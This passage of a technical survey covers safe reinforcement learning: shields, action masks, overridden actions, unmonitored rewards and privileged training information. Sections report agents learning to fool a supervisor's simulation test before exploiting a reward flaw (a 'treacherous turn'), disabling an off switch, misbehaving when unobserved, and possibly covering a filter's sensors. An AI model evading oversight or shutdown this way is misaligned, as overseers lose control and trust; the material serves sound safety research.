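Building a shield can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the length of the rule, whereas the number of truth values a mask has to track grows only linearly with its formulas. Varricchione and colleagues also prove that for every shield there is a mask that blocks the same actions, as long as the mask's fluents include the state of the shield's abstract model, the shield's observations and the agent's actions. But with a mask, the designer has to do the planning. For the tank, the designer must work out the values 93 and 4 before writing the formulas, and the mask will enforce a wrong value, such as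 95 instead of 93, if the designer miscalculates.

### Safety and optimality need different information

Varricchione and colleagues guarantee that the agent never takes an action whose formula is false, either during training or later. This guarantee depends only on the overseer's sensors being right about the fluents. It holds regardless of what, if anything, the agent observes about age and how well it learns. To prevent harm, the mask also needs formulas that describe the danger correctly.

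Theorem 1 also shows that an agent using ordinary reinforcement learning can find the best policy among all those that obey the mask. To do this, the agent needs more than a list of permitted actions. Its state becomes a pair (s, v), where s stands for its own features and v records which of the mask's subformulas are true. Every fluent in a formula is itself a subformula, so at the party v records whether each guest is a minor, and the theorem applies only if the robot is given this information.

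De Giacomo and colleagues give the agent only the automaton state and hide the fluents, which causes a problem in the proof of their Theorem 6. The masking theorem avoids this problem because the agent's state includes the fluents that help predict the next ones. Varricchione and colleagues say an advantage of their method is that the mask and the agent can use different features. The safety guarantee does allow this, but the optimality guarantee holds when the agent also has the mask's features.

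A robot that receives only the list is just as safe as one that also knows the guests' ages, but it may do worse. Suppose the robot has to pick up a drink before it goes to a new guest, and a quarter of the guests are minors. Delivering a beer earns 1 point, delivering a cola earns 0.6, and each trip back for another drink loses 0.2. A robot that knows the ages brings the right drink each time and earns 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.90 points per guest. A robot that doesn't know them does best by bringing beer first and going back for a cola if it cannot serve the beer. It earns 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.85. Neither robot serves beer to a minor, and the difference of 0.05 points comes entirely from the extra trips.

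### What a mask gives away

The robot that goes back for a cola has just found out something about the guest. Before it looked at the list, the chance that this guest was a minor was one quarter. If the robot is holding a beer beside a guest who hasn't had a drink, "serve" disappears from the list when the guest is a minor and stays on it otherwise. By Bayes' rule,

P(minor | no "serve") = (1 × ¼) / (1 × ¼ + 0 × ¾) = 1.

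If "serve" is on the list, the chance falls to 0. A robot with a memory could carry one beer from guest to guest and sort all the guests into adults and minors.

The robot can be this certain only because it knows that nothing else could have removed "serve". Suppose half the guests, regardless of age, have had a drink, and the robot has lost track of which ones. "Serve" is then missing for 1 − ¾ × ½ = ⅝ of the guests, and the chance that one of them is a minor is ¼ ÷ ⅝ = 0.4. The robot must also know the rule to conclude that a guest is a minor. Otherwise it learns only that the guest may not have beer, which is still enough for choosing drinks.

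An overseer can't prevent this leak without making the mask worse. If the list permits beer for adults and forbids it for minors, the agent can use it to tell them apart. Forbidding beer for everyone would prevent the leak, but it would also deny beer to adults.

### The party and the boat race

Varricchione and colleagues compared their mask with a restraining bolt in a simulated party on a 5 × 5 grid, with four guests, some of them children. Both agents used the same learning algorithm and settings, in 10 runs of 4,000 iterations each. The agent with the bolt broke the rule a median of 164.5 times per run, or about once every 24 iterations. The masked agent could not break it. The masked agent also earned more reward and took less time to learn to complete all four servings.

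The violations happened during training, when the agent deliberately tries random actions, so they don't measure how often its finished policy would break the rule. Varricchione and colleagues attribute the faster learning to the agent having fewer actions to choose from. But their method also adds the subformulas to the agent's state, so the agent can identify minors, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

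Their other experiment used Boat Race, the environment mentioned earlier in which a boat should sail laps but can collect rewards by moving back and forth. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 3 for entering a checkpoint clockwise. Moving off a checkpoint and back onto it therefore earns 1 point in two steps. A full lap takes eight steps and passes four checkpoints, so it earns 12 − 8 = 4 points. Both earn half a point per step, so the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer laps.

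The mask restricts the boat's moves according to the last checkpoint it visited. For example, the boat may move west only if its last checkpoint was the east or south one. The designers' score is the number of clockwise moves minus the number of anticlockwise ones, with a maximum of 100. In 10 runs of 200,000 training steps, the masked agent learned the optimal policy, while the unmasked agent ended with a median score of 0. However, the mask leaves the boat little to do except sail laps, since after the north checkpoint it allows only moves east and south. The mask closed a loophole the designers already knew about, and it would not have helped them find one.

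### Shields with a coarser view than the agent's

A shield can also have less information about the current state than the agent does. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) study agents that may observe the full state while the shield receives only an abstract version of it. The exact transition probabilities are also unknown, so the shield uses a range for each one, estimated from samples.

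In this case, the probability that the agent ever breaks the rule must be at most p. The shield tracks a "violation budget", the amount of risk the agent may still take, which starts at p. It permits a choice only if the expected budget needed afterwards, under the worst probabilities in the ranges, is no greater than the current budget. The agent may choose at random among actions, in which case the shield applies this test to the whole mixture.

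Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any agent that obeys this shield breaks the rule with probability at most p, and that the shield always leaves it a way to continue. The proof requires a finite abstraction that keeps what matters to the rule, and a way to act whose worst-case risk from the starting state is at most p. It also requires the ranges to contain the true probabilities, which the method ensures only with a chosen level of confidence (95% in the experiments).

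The proof that the shield also permits the best safe policy, or one close to it, requires another condition, called "conditionally deterministic". The sequence of abstract states and actions must determine the full sequence of states. To see why this matters, suppose the robot has one order to deliver, the rule allows a 1% risk of a collision, and a shortcut carries a 10% risk. One order in ten is urgent. A robot that takes the shortcut only for urgent orders has an overall risk of 1%, which the rule allows. But a shield that can't observe which orders are urgent detects only a 10% risk and blocks the shortcut. It would let the robot take the shortcut at random one time in ten, which is equally safe, but most of those trips would be for orders that aren't urgent.

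Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on media streaming, a grid world and Pacman. With few samples, shields that used a single estimate for each probability often fell short of the required safety, even though their agents earned high rewards. Shields that used ranges met the requirement, except in one version of Pacman, where small samples gave ranges so wide that no shield could meet it, so the researchers had to collect more data. They measured safety over 15 episodes per configuration and averaged over three random seeds, which is not much for estimating a small risk.

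### Shields that have to work out the state

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) studies a shield that receives the same incomplete observations as the agent but has the advantage of a model. After each observation, it updates the set of all states the environment could be in. This set is simpler than the belief state described earlier because it contains no probabilities. The shield permits an action only if the agent can still stay safe afterwards, whatever it observes next and whichever possible state is the real one.

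The model therefore only needs to list the transitions that can happen. If the rule is just to avoid certain states, the list may include transitions that never happen, but it must not leave out any that do. If the agent also has to reach a goal, the list has to be exact.

Carr and colleagues trained agents for 5,000 episodes in each of six grid-based domains. On average, the agent broke the safety rule in 3,153 episodes without a shield and in none with one. When they switched the shield off abruptly after 1,000 episodes, the agent broke the rule in 1,867 episodes, compared with 27 when they phased it out gradually. Shielded agents also often learned faster. In Obstacle, a maze of traps, an agent moving at random lasted about 12 steps before it hit a trap. With a shield, it reached the exit after about 47 random steps.

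In a domain called Evade, the shield hardly helped the agent learn. The agent has to reach a door before a faster robot catches it, and it can see only part of the grid unless it stops to scan. The shield seldom blocked a move, and when it did, the agent usually had an equally good one or could scan to narrow down where the other robot was. The blocked moves would rarely have led to a collision, so an unshielded agent lost little by making them. The shield also doesn't direct the agent towards the door. An agent moving at random reached the door about 1% of the time without the shield and 8% with it.

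### When the sensors or the model are wrong

Even when the shield works exactly as designed, a small error in its model or its sensor reading can let the tank overflow. If the inflow can reach 3 litres per second instead of 2, opening the valve at 93 litres can raise the level to 93 + 9 = 102. If the flow rates are right but the gauge reads 2 litres too low, the valve may open at a true level of 95, and the water can reach 101.

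Some model errors show up during use, when the shield observes something that its model rules out. Alshiekh and colleagues count the game as won for the agent from that point, since a shield only has to work in environments that fit its model. Every action then counts as safe, and the shield stops blocking anything. A designer who wants the shield to become more careful after such an observation has to build that in.

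If no model is available at the start, the shield can learn one. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, build a model from the agent's experience during training and regularly update the shield to match. The shield blocks actions that have led to harm before, and others that the model treats as similar. It permits actions the agent has never tried, so that the agent can explore. The method substantially reduced harmful events in their experiments, but it can't rule them out, because the model learns about a danger only after something has gone wrong.

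Sensors that sometimes misclassify cause a different problem. Suppose the overseer estimates age from a camera, and the classifier occasionally labels a minor as an adult. A shield like that of Carr and colleagues, which accounts only for what is possible, can then never rule out that a guest is a minor, so it blocks beer for everyone. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) instead uses the classifier's error rates, estimated as ranges from labelled examples. Its shield permits an action if the probability that the action is safe meets a threshold even under the least favourable error rates in those ranges.

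Their worked example has two states that never change, so it fits the party. Say that the chance that a guest is an adult lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The classifier answers "adult" for 70–90% of adults and for 20–40% of minors, and it has just answered "adult" for this guest. The chance that the guest really is one is then

- at least (0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54
- at most (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.87.

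With a threshold of 0.5 the robot may serve the beer, and with a threshold of 0.6 it may not. At 0.5, close to half of the guests it serves in this situation could be minors, so the method does not guarantee that no minor gets alcohol. The weaker guarantee it does give depends on the true error rates lying within the ranges, and they may not if the overseer collected its examples in daylight and the party is held by candlelight. The full method was too slow for the largest test problems, so Scarbro and Mangal offer a faster version that uses sampling but lacks the guarantee.

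### When no permitted action is left

Varricchione and colleagues assume that the mask always permits at least one action. At the party this is easy to satisfy, because the robot can move on when it can't serve. For the tank, their formulas, taken literally, can break the assumption even when nothing has gone wrong. They permit "open" only at 93 litres or below, even if the valve is already open. Suppose the valve opens at 93 and the level is 95 a second later. The mask now forbids "open" because the level is above 93, and "close" because the valve has been open for only one second, so the controller has no permitted action.

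The solution is to apply the 93- and 4-litre limits only to switching the valve. Leaving an open valve open for one more second is safe up to 97 litres, and leaving a closed valve closed is safe down to 2 litres. With these extra limits, the controller always has a permitted action.

In work by Carr and colleagues, a shield whose rule is only to avoid certain states can end up blocking every action. They prevent this by requiring that the agent can still reach its goal, which keeps it out of dead ends. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) points out that agents can get into such "stuck" states even when perception is perfect. Its own shield, which has no access to the true state, is designed only for local safety, meaning that after each permitted action a safe way to continue very likely exists, though the shield may not recognise it.

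A designer can also choose a default action for when the list is empty. The party robot could stand still. The tank has no neutral option, because its valve is always either open or closed.

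## How learners adapt to overridden actions and unobserved rewards

Suppose the party robot reaches for the wine, a shield makes it pour juice instead, and the robot earns 1 point. The robot has to credit that point to an action. If it credits the wine it chose, it learns that choosing wine works well at this chair. If it credits the juice it poured, it learns that pouring juice works well there, but it learns nothing about wine. Details like this in the learning algorithm affect whether training teaches an agent to work around its overseer.

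### A decision process with overrides

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the MDP to cover such cases. Its modified-action Markov decision process adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the agent performs action a in state s when its policy is π. In an ordinary MDP this equals π(a | s), the probability that the policy chooses a, but with overrides the two can differ. For example, if a shield blocks wine at chair two, P_A for wine there is 0 whatever the policy.

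Because the function takes the whole policy as input, an override can depend on what the agent would do in other situations. For example, an overseer could test the policy in a simulation before letting the agent act. The function also covers unintended changes, such as when a damaged motor can no longer make certain movements.

### Which learning objectives respond

In an ordinary MDP, the common reinforcement learning objectives all lead to an optimal policy. Langlois and Everitt showed that these objectives can lead to different policies when overrides occur during training.

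The simplest objective is to find the policy that receives the most reward in practice. Evolution strategies pursue this objective by trying many slightly different policies, adding up the reward each one receives, and moving towards the better ones. Overrides affect these totals, so the result is the best policy given the overrides (Proposition 1). If avoiding an override raises the total, the algorithm favours policies that avoid it.

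Q-learning instead estimates Q(s, a), the value of performing action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Its estimates should satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over the next action a′, and E is the average over possible next states s′. P_A does not appear in this equation. The reward and the next state depend on the action the agent performed, and taking the maximum assumes that the agent will be free to take the best action next. The solution is therefore the same as in an MDP without overrides (Proposition 2), and the agent acts as if it will carry out every action it chooses.

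Another algorithm, Sarsa, replaces the maximum with the value of a particular next action. With overrides, this could be either of two actions:

- The "virtual" version draws a′ from the agent's own policy. P_A is again absent, and the result is again the optimal policy for a world without overrides (Proposition 3).
- The "empirical" version uses the action the agent really performs next, drawn from P_A. Its values correctly include later overrides (Proposition 4). But when the agent picks its current action, it still compares the values as if that action will go ahead. It plans around future overrides and ignores the one about to happen.

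The empirical objective sometimes has no solution. Langlois and Everitt construct a small example in which every candidate policy makes a different one look better.

Their convergence proofs assume that the agent observes which action it actually performed, and that it performs every action in every state infinitely often. A strict shield violates the second assumption. If the shield always prevents the robot from serving wine at chair two, the robot never observes the result, and its estimate for that action stays at the starting value.

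### Avoiding the overseer and fooling it

An agent can avoid overrides in two ways. It can steer the world towards states where overrides are rarer, as when the party robot serves guests in a hallway that the overseer's camera doesn't cover. Langlois and Everitt call a reason to do this an adversarial state incentive. The agent can also change its policy to one that doesn't trigger overrides, for example by behaving well in the overseer's simulation, and they call a reason to do this an adversarial policy incentive. Direct reward maximisation allows both incentives, and the empirical policy value allows only the first. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa allow neither.

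To test this, they built an environment in which the agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or for real, with a 10% chance of ending up in the other setting. Completing the task earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns one more point in either setting. Whenever the agent is about to act for real, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, which costs 3 points.

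The averages in this table follow from those rewards and the 10% chance:

| Algorithm | Setting chosen | Choice in simulation | Choice in reality | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit, forced to abort | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit, forced to abort | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit, forced to abort | 0.6 |
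| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. An honest policy, which chooses reality and completes the task in both settings, would average 1.8.

Q-learning values exploiting in reality at 3 points, so it expects 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 but gets −2.6. This shortfall never corrects the estimate, because the algorithm attributes the 3-point loss to "abort", the action the agent performed. Evolution strategies found the policy that passes the supervisor's test and then exploits the flaw, although they needed orders of magnitude more training data. Langlois and Everitt compare this to a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until its overseers trust it with higher stakes. They say Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because their repeated attempts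 show the overseer that the reward is flawed.

The policy that fooled the supervisor consists of nine numbers, one for each of three actions in three states. It contains no model of the supervisor, and the algorithm that produced it received only the total reward of each policy it tried. Training can therefore adapt an agent to the overseer's criterion even if the agent neither observes nor represents that criterion.

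*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A thermostat doesn't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that. Similarly, a trained policy that no longer changes usually doesn't count as an agent under this definition, while the training process does. Here too, the adapting happened in training, so searching the nine numbers for knowledge of the supervisor would find nothing.

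### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt also used two of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds. In the one where a button disables a tile that can halt the agent, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa did not press the button, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies did. However, individual runs of virtual Sarsa switched between strategies during training, probably because of a fixed learning rate.

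In the other environment, a bottle of whisky is on the way to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but from then on random actions replace 90% of the agent's choices. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, and the other two algorithms avoided it. An algorithm that ignores overrides doesn't disable its off switch, but for the same reason it doesn't avoid damaging itself.

A designer can sometimes get the right behaviour in both cases by choosing which action the agent records. Q-learning ignores the override if it receives the performed action, so the designer could report that action for interruptions. If it receives only the chosen action, it treats the override as part of the environment and learns to avoid states where its choices go wrong, so the designer could report the chosen action for whisky. This works only if the override depends on what the policy chooses in the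 current state, so it would not work for a supervisor that tests the policy in simulation.

Leike and colleagues had suggested that how an algorithm responds to overrides depends on whether it learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or about another one, as Q-learning does. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it learns about its own policy and still ignores overrides. The response depends instead on the algorithm's objective. In a further test by Langlois and Everitt, overrides favoured whichever actions the policy rarely chose. Evolution strategies earned 0.55 points on average, Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa earned −0.46, and REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that adjusts action probabilities directly, earned −0.54. Langlois and Everitt's account does not yet cover every common objective, and they left a precise description of REINFORCE's behaviour to future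 work.

### When many choices lead to one action

When actions are numbers, such as speeds or angles, a common safety filter replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Suppose a valve can open to any degree and the safe limit is 60%. Choices of 61%, 80% and 100% all open the valve to 60%, with the same reward and next state. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. If the best setting is 40% and the policy currently chooses 80%, a slightly higher or lower choice makes no difference, so the learner has no sign that it should go lower. When an action consists of several numbers, the learner loses this information only in directions at right angles to the safety boundary.

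Markgraf and colleagues compare treating the filter as part of the environment with treating it as part of the policy. In the first case, the learner records the action it chose, and its critic, a network that estimates the value of actions, becomes flat beyond the limit. In the second, the learner records the safe action and calculates how that action would change if the policy chose differently. Beyond the limit it wouldn't change, so the policy never gets a correction in that direction. With the filter in the environment, the critic is perfectly flat only if it is perfectly accurate, and errors in its estimates can leave a slope for the learner to follow.

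In principle, the best achievable result is the same whether the filter is placed in the environment or in the policy. For some algorithms with randomised policies and a critic that values only states, even the updates are identical. The placements differ for deterministic policies. In simulations, a filter in the environment did clearly better at balancing a quadrotor drone, navigating around obstacles and managing a building's energy use. A filter in the policy did slightly better at balancing a pendulum, but several of its training runs failed to converge in the harder tasks.

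The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the chosen action and the safe one. With a penalty weight of 1, setting the valve to 80% incurs a penalty of (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04 and setting it to 70% incurs 0.01, which pushes the learner toward lower settings. Below 60% the penalty is zero, and the ordinary rewards can guide the learner to 40%. Such corrections helped in most of the tasks. With them, a filter in the policy could match or beat one in the environment, though it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. Markgraf and colleagues report only the best of four penalty weights for each method, so the results may somewhat overstate the benefit of the corrections.

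A penalty for overrides also gives the agent a reason to avoid them by any means available. An agent that controls only a valve can avoid them only by choosing safer settings. An agent that could also cover the filter's sensors might get more reward by doing that.

### Taking the filter away

Langlois and Everitt give the example of a supervisor who stops a self-driving car from leaving the road during training but is absent afterwards. The car should not come to depend on these interventions, but an agent trained with a filter can easily learn to do so. Markgraf and colleagues illustrate this with a policy for the drone, trained with the filter as part of the environment and without a penalty. Over 50 updates in one fixed state, the policy's chosen actions settled outside the safe set. The filter would make each of them safe, but without it the drone would act unsafely.

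In the experiment by Carr and colleagues described earlier, agents that abruptly lost their shield broke the rule in nearly half of the remaining episodes. Phasing the shield out gradually prevented almost all of these violations. This suggests that an agent's dependence on the shield isn't permanent if the agent can keep learning as the protection weakens.

It can only learn the rule this way if its rewards reflect the rule. The party robot earns a point for each delivery and loses nothing when a minor gets beer, so only the shield enforces the ban. Without the shield, the robot would serve minors however long it had trained. Even if the reward did penalise serving minors, the robot would have to learn about the penalty, and a strict shield never lets it find out. This would limit even an algorithm that ignores overrides, which otherwise learns the best policy for a world without them. An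 overseer who intends to remove the shield could instead penalise the robot for each blocked attempt.

### Rewards that exist but go unseen

An agent may also be unable to see the overseer's verdict. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot that receives feedback only when its owner or a sensor is observing it. If it spills water while nobody is home, it gets no feedback, but the spill is just as bad.

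Their model adds a second process to the MDP, called the monitor, with its own states, actions and rewards. At each step the monitor either passes on the environment's reward or returns the symbol ⊥, which means the agent observes no reward. The agent's goal is to maximise the sum of all environment rewards, including those it never sees, plus the monitor's own rewards, which are often penalties for being monitored. Unlike in a partially observable MDP, the agent sees the full state, even when it doesn't see the reward.

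An agent that treats an unobserved reward (⊥) as zero can learn behavior that loses points. In one example, an agent moves between states A, B and C, and can ask for monitoring at any step without penalty. Going from B to A loses 10 points and going back earns 2. A round trip between B and C earns 1 point and loses 1. An agent that treats ⊥ as zero learns to go to A unmonitored and ask for monitoring on the way back. It counts a gain of 2 points per round trip but actually loses 8.

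Parisi and colleagues tested five ways to handle missing rewards on a 3 × 3 grid. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 10 for entering a penalty cell. A button switches the monitor on or off, and the agent loses 0.2 points for each step with the monitor on. The best policy avoids the penalty cells and switches the monitor off if it starts on.

- An agent that read ⊥ as zero walked through penalty cells unmonitored, then switched the monitor on before collecting the goal.
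- An agent that discarded steps without a visible reward left the monitor on, and moved at random whenever it was off.
- Two agents that kept separate values for environment and monitor rewards learned to avoid the penalty cells. One of them got stuck against a wall in the starting corner when the monitor was on, and the other never switched the monitor off.
- An agent that learned a reward model found the best policy in all 100 runs. Its model was a table of the average reward seen for each state and action, which it used whenever the real reward was missing.

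The reward model works because it leaves out the monitor. Once the agent has seen a penalty, it expects the same penalty whether or not anyone is watching. In the earlier gridworld with a supervisor, the penalty disappeared when the supervisor was away, so the agent could get the most reward by misbehaving then. In a monitored MDP, the designers assume the reward is the same with or without monitoring, and they can build that assumption into the learner.

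Parisi and colleagues prove that this method finds an optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions, the agent can keep returning to every state, and the monitor never reports a false reward. Every environment reward must also be visible under some circumstances.

### Paying to see the reward

An agent that is able to observe every reward may still never choose to. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The agent starts one step from the small coin. It sees a coin's value only if it first presses a button, and it loses points for pressing it.

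Many algorithms explore optimistically. They start with high value estimates for untried actions and lower them if the observed rewards are smaller. Suppose the left coin is worth 1, the right coin is worth 10 and is four steps away, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent initially values each coin at 20. The left coin then looks worth 20 and the right one 20 × 0.9³ ≈ 14.6. Pressing the button first makes either plan look worse. The agent therefore takes the left coin, but it does not observe the reward, so it keeps its estimate and repeats the choice in every episode. It earns 1 point each time, while the right coin would bring 10 × 0.9³ ≈ 7.3 after discounting.

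The agent has to press the button to learn what the coins are worth, even though pressing it never looks like the best action. Once it knows, it should collect the large coin without pressing the button. The algorithm in *Beyond Optimism* separates exploring from earning reward. It regularly heads for the state-action pair it has tried least, and does so less often as it gains experience.

### When the reward can never be seen

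If some rewards stay hidden whatever the agent does, several reward functions fit everything it could observe. The problem is unsolvable if no single policy is optimal for all of them. In the extreme case, which Parisi and colleagues call hopeless, every policy is optimal for some reward function that fits. This happens, for example, if the monitor always returns ⊥, which means the reward is hidden.

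*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) targets the minimax-optimal policy, which is the one with the best guaranteed result. If the agent knows the lowest possible reward, the worst case for every policy is that all hidden rewards equal that minimum, because lowering a hidden reward can never raise a policy's total. The minimax-optimal policy is the best policy for that case, so it avoids actions with hidden rewards unless they are worth taking even at the minimum reward.

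In one example, one action leads to a snake and another to gold bars. A third leads to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the agent can never see which. In the test environment, the reward is −10 for the snake, 0.1 for the gold and 1 for the chest. An agent that knew the odds should therefore take the third action only if the chest were more than about 92% likely. A minimax agent takes the gold even if the chest is 99% likely, because it considers only the worst case. This caution makes sense when the agent has no reliable odds and the possible loss is large.

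An agent that assumes the worst from the start would never discover rewards that it could have seen. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In some, the agent tries to reveal rewards it hasn't yet seen, and in the others it acts as if any reward still unseen were the minimum. The algorithm did better than the one from *Beyond Optimism* on 43 of 48 benchmarks and about equally well on the other five. It also found the minimax-optimal policy when the monitor revealed rewards only 5% of the time while switched on. In that test, an agent that knew in advance how the monitor worked needed about 30% fewer steps.

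The older algorithm kept entering cells with a hidden penalty of 10 points because its estimates for them started at random and nothing corrected them. Kazemipour and colleagues note that starting with pessimistic estimates would solve this in the long run. Their own algorithm needed manual tuning for each environment. It also counts visits to individual states, so it doesn't extend directly to very large problems.

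A neural network can sometimes predict rewards that are formally impossible to learn. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, trained a simulated robot to water plants in a room where it saw rewards only in the left half. Its observations did not rule out the possibility that watering was bad on the right. Yet with a network trained on rewards from the left half, the robot watered plants almost equally well on both sides.

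The researchers then placed cacti in the unmonitored half, where the robot lost a point for watering one but never saw the loss. The robot watered cacti about as often as other plants, even though its input marked them differently. In a further test, the robot could see the rewards for watering cacti, but the unmonitored half also held unfamiliar plants. It watered one unfamiliar kind about four times per episode, roughly as often as ordinary plants. That plant's code in the input happened to be the exact opposite of the cactus code, which may have made it look especially worth watering.

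To make the robot more cautious, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. The models' predictions tend to differ for plants missing from their training data. The researchers repeatedly drew ten models and improved the policy's average result under the five most pessimistic. This cut watering of the unfamiliar plant by about 80%, while the robot watered ordinary plants in the unmonitored half 17% more often. Using only the most pessimistic model of each ten gave almost the same result.

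## Training with information the agent will not have later

During training, an overseer can often use facts that the agent will not have once deployed. A simulator records what is behind every door, and a set of maths problems may come with worked solutions. In 2009, Vapnik and Vashist called this learning using privileged information. In ordinary supervised learning, each training example pairs an input x with the correct output y. With privileged information, each example also contains extra data x*, such as a doctor's notes on an X-ray, but the finished system must produce y from x alone.

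In reinforcement learning, the extra information can go to a teacher, a critic or a grader. What the agent (here also called the student) must be able to infer depends on which of them has it:

- A teacher uses the information to choose actions, and the student copies them. This works only where the student can infer the teacher's action from its own observations.
- A critic uses it to estimate how much reward will follow, and is discarded after training. The student doesn't have to infer the hidden facts, but it can learn only those choices that its own observations support.
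- A grader uses it to score what the student has done. To score well every time, the student must either infer the hidden fact or find behaviour that works whatever the fact is.

### Copying a teacher that knows the answer

A prize worth 1 point lies behind one of two doors, with equal probability. Opening the wrong door loses 1 point, and looking behind the doors first loses 0.1 points. A teacher that knows where the prize is always opens the right door without looking, because looking would only lose it 0.1 points.

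The student sees two identical doors. The teacher opens the left one in half of the demonstrations and the right one in the other half. The student therefore learns to open each door half the time and never to look, which earns 0 points on average. The best student would look first and earn 0.9.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between the two policies the imitation gap. Let f(s) be what the student observes in state s, including its memory of earlier steps. They prove that a student which imitates as well as it can will learn

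π_student(o) = E[π_teacher(s) | f(s) = o].

The student learns the average of what the teacher does in all the states that look the same to the student, and more demonstrations would not help.

Further training with rewards may not help either. In one of Weihs and colleagues' examples, the first of several doors gives 1 point but needs a long code, which the student can find only by trial and error. One of the other doors, chosen at random each time, gives 2 points, and the rest lose 2. With four doors, a student that copies a teacher who knows which door gives 2 points averages −⅔. To do better, it has to unlearn what it copied and then find the code, so it would have been better off without the teacher. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) describes a version in which the student can listen for a tiger behind one of two doors, but the teacher, who knows where the tiger is,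 never demonstrates listening.

A teacher that knows less can be more useful. If the teacher in the two-door problem didn't know where the prize was, it would look first, and a student that copied it would earn 0.9. Weihs and colleagues found that students with limited vision, searching for a goal in a grid world, learned best from teachers whose view was closest to their own.

When the teacher is fixed, their method has the student imitate it only in some situations. A second network, which receives only the student's observations, is trained to predict the teacher's action. The student mostly imitates the teacher when this prediction is accurate and mostly learns from rewards otherwise. Before the student looks, the second network can't predict which door the teacher will open, so the student learns from rewards and can discover that looking leads to more reward. After the student looks,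 the prediction is easy, and the student can copy the teacher. Across a range of simulated tasks, this method did better than imitation alone, rewards alone, or fixed combinations of the two.

### A critic that sees more than the actor

Actor-critic methods train two networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates values. Training changes the actor in the direction of the policy gradient:

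∇J = E[ Σ γᵗ Q(hₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

J is the average total reward, and hₜ is the history of everything the actor has observed and done up to step t. The term ∇ log π is the change that makes action aₜ more likely, and the action's value Q determines how strongly to apply it. In an asymmetric method, only the critic has privileged information.

In 2018, Pinto and colleagues introduced an early asymmetric method that gave the critic only the true state. But the state alone doesn't determine how much reward will follow, because the actor chooses its actions from its history. In the two-door problem, the state is the position of the prize. Looking doesn't move the prize, so this critic assigns the same value before and after a look.

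Suppose the actor looks and then opens the right door in 2% of episodes, and guesses in the rest. It can expect about 0 points before looking and 1 point after. The critic's single value is an average of the two, which is below 0.04 because few visits to the state follow a look. If the algorithm values an action as its immediate reward plus the critic's value for the next state, it values looking at less than −0.1 + 0.04 = −0.06. Guessing is worth 0, so the actor learns to look even less often, although looking is really worth 0.9.

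Baisero and Amato removed this bias in 2022 by giving the critic the history as well as the state. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, prove that the full state isn't necessary. The critic may receive any signal i that depends on the state, provided that it also receives the history. For a given history, the informed value averages out to the ordinary one:

E[Q(h, i, a) | h] = Q(h, a)

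The actor doesn't see i, so ∇ log π(a | h) is the same whatever i is, and only this average affects the gradient. For example, a critic that is given the prize's location assigns opening the left door a value of 1 in half of the episodes and −1 in the other half. These values average to zero, so the actor doesn't learn to favour either door. The critic assigns looking a value of 0.9 in every episode, so the actor learns to look.

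The signal can even be the action an expert would take, so a teacher's knowledge can help the student learn without the student copying the teacher. The theorem assumes exact values, but a trained critic only approximates them. The objective also stays the same, so the best policy is still the best one for an actor that doesn't see i.

Ebi and colleagues compared their informed critic with an ordinary one on 12 benchmarks, with 20 runs of each. The informed critic learned faster and more steadily in the six navigation tasks. Results in the other six were mixed. The ordinary critic did best in one memory task, but failed to converge within 2 million steps in a pole-balancing task that both kinds of asymmetric critic handled well. For these six tasks, they show only the best of their informed variants, which favours their method.

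They also built an artificial task whose state had five features. The actor saw the first two, but the reward depended almost entirely on the fourth and fifth. Giving the critic the fourth and fifth features as well raised the total reward in tests during training by about 16%. Adding only the irrelevant third feature raised it by 2%, and adding all three raised it by 12%. Results varied by about 15% from run to run, so giving the critic the full state may not be worse than adding only the fourth and fifth features.

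### When the extra information provably saves effort

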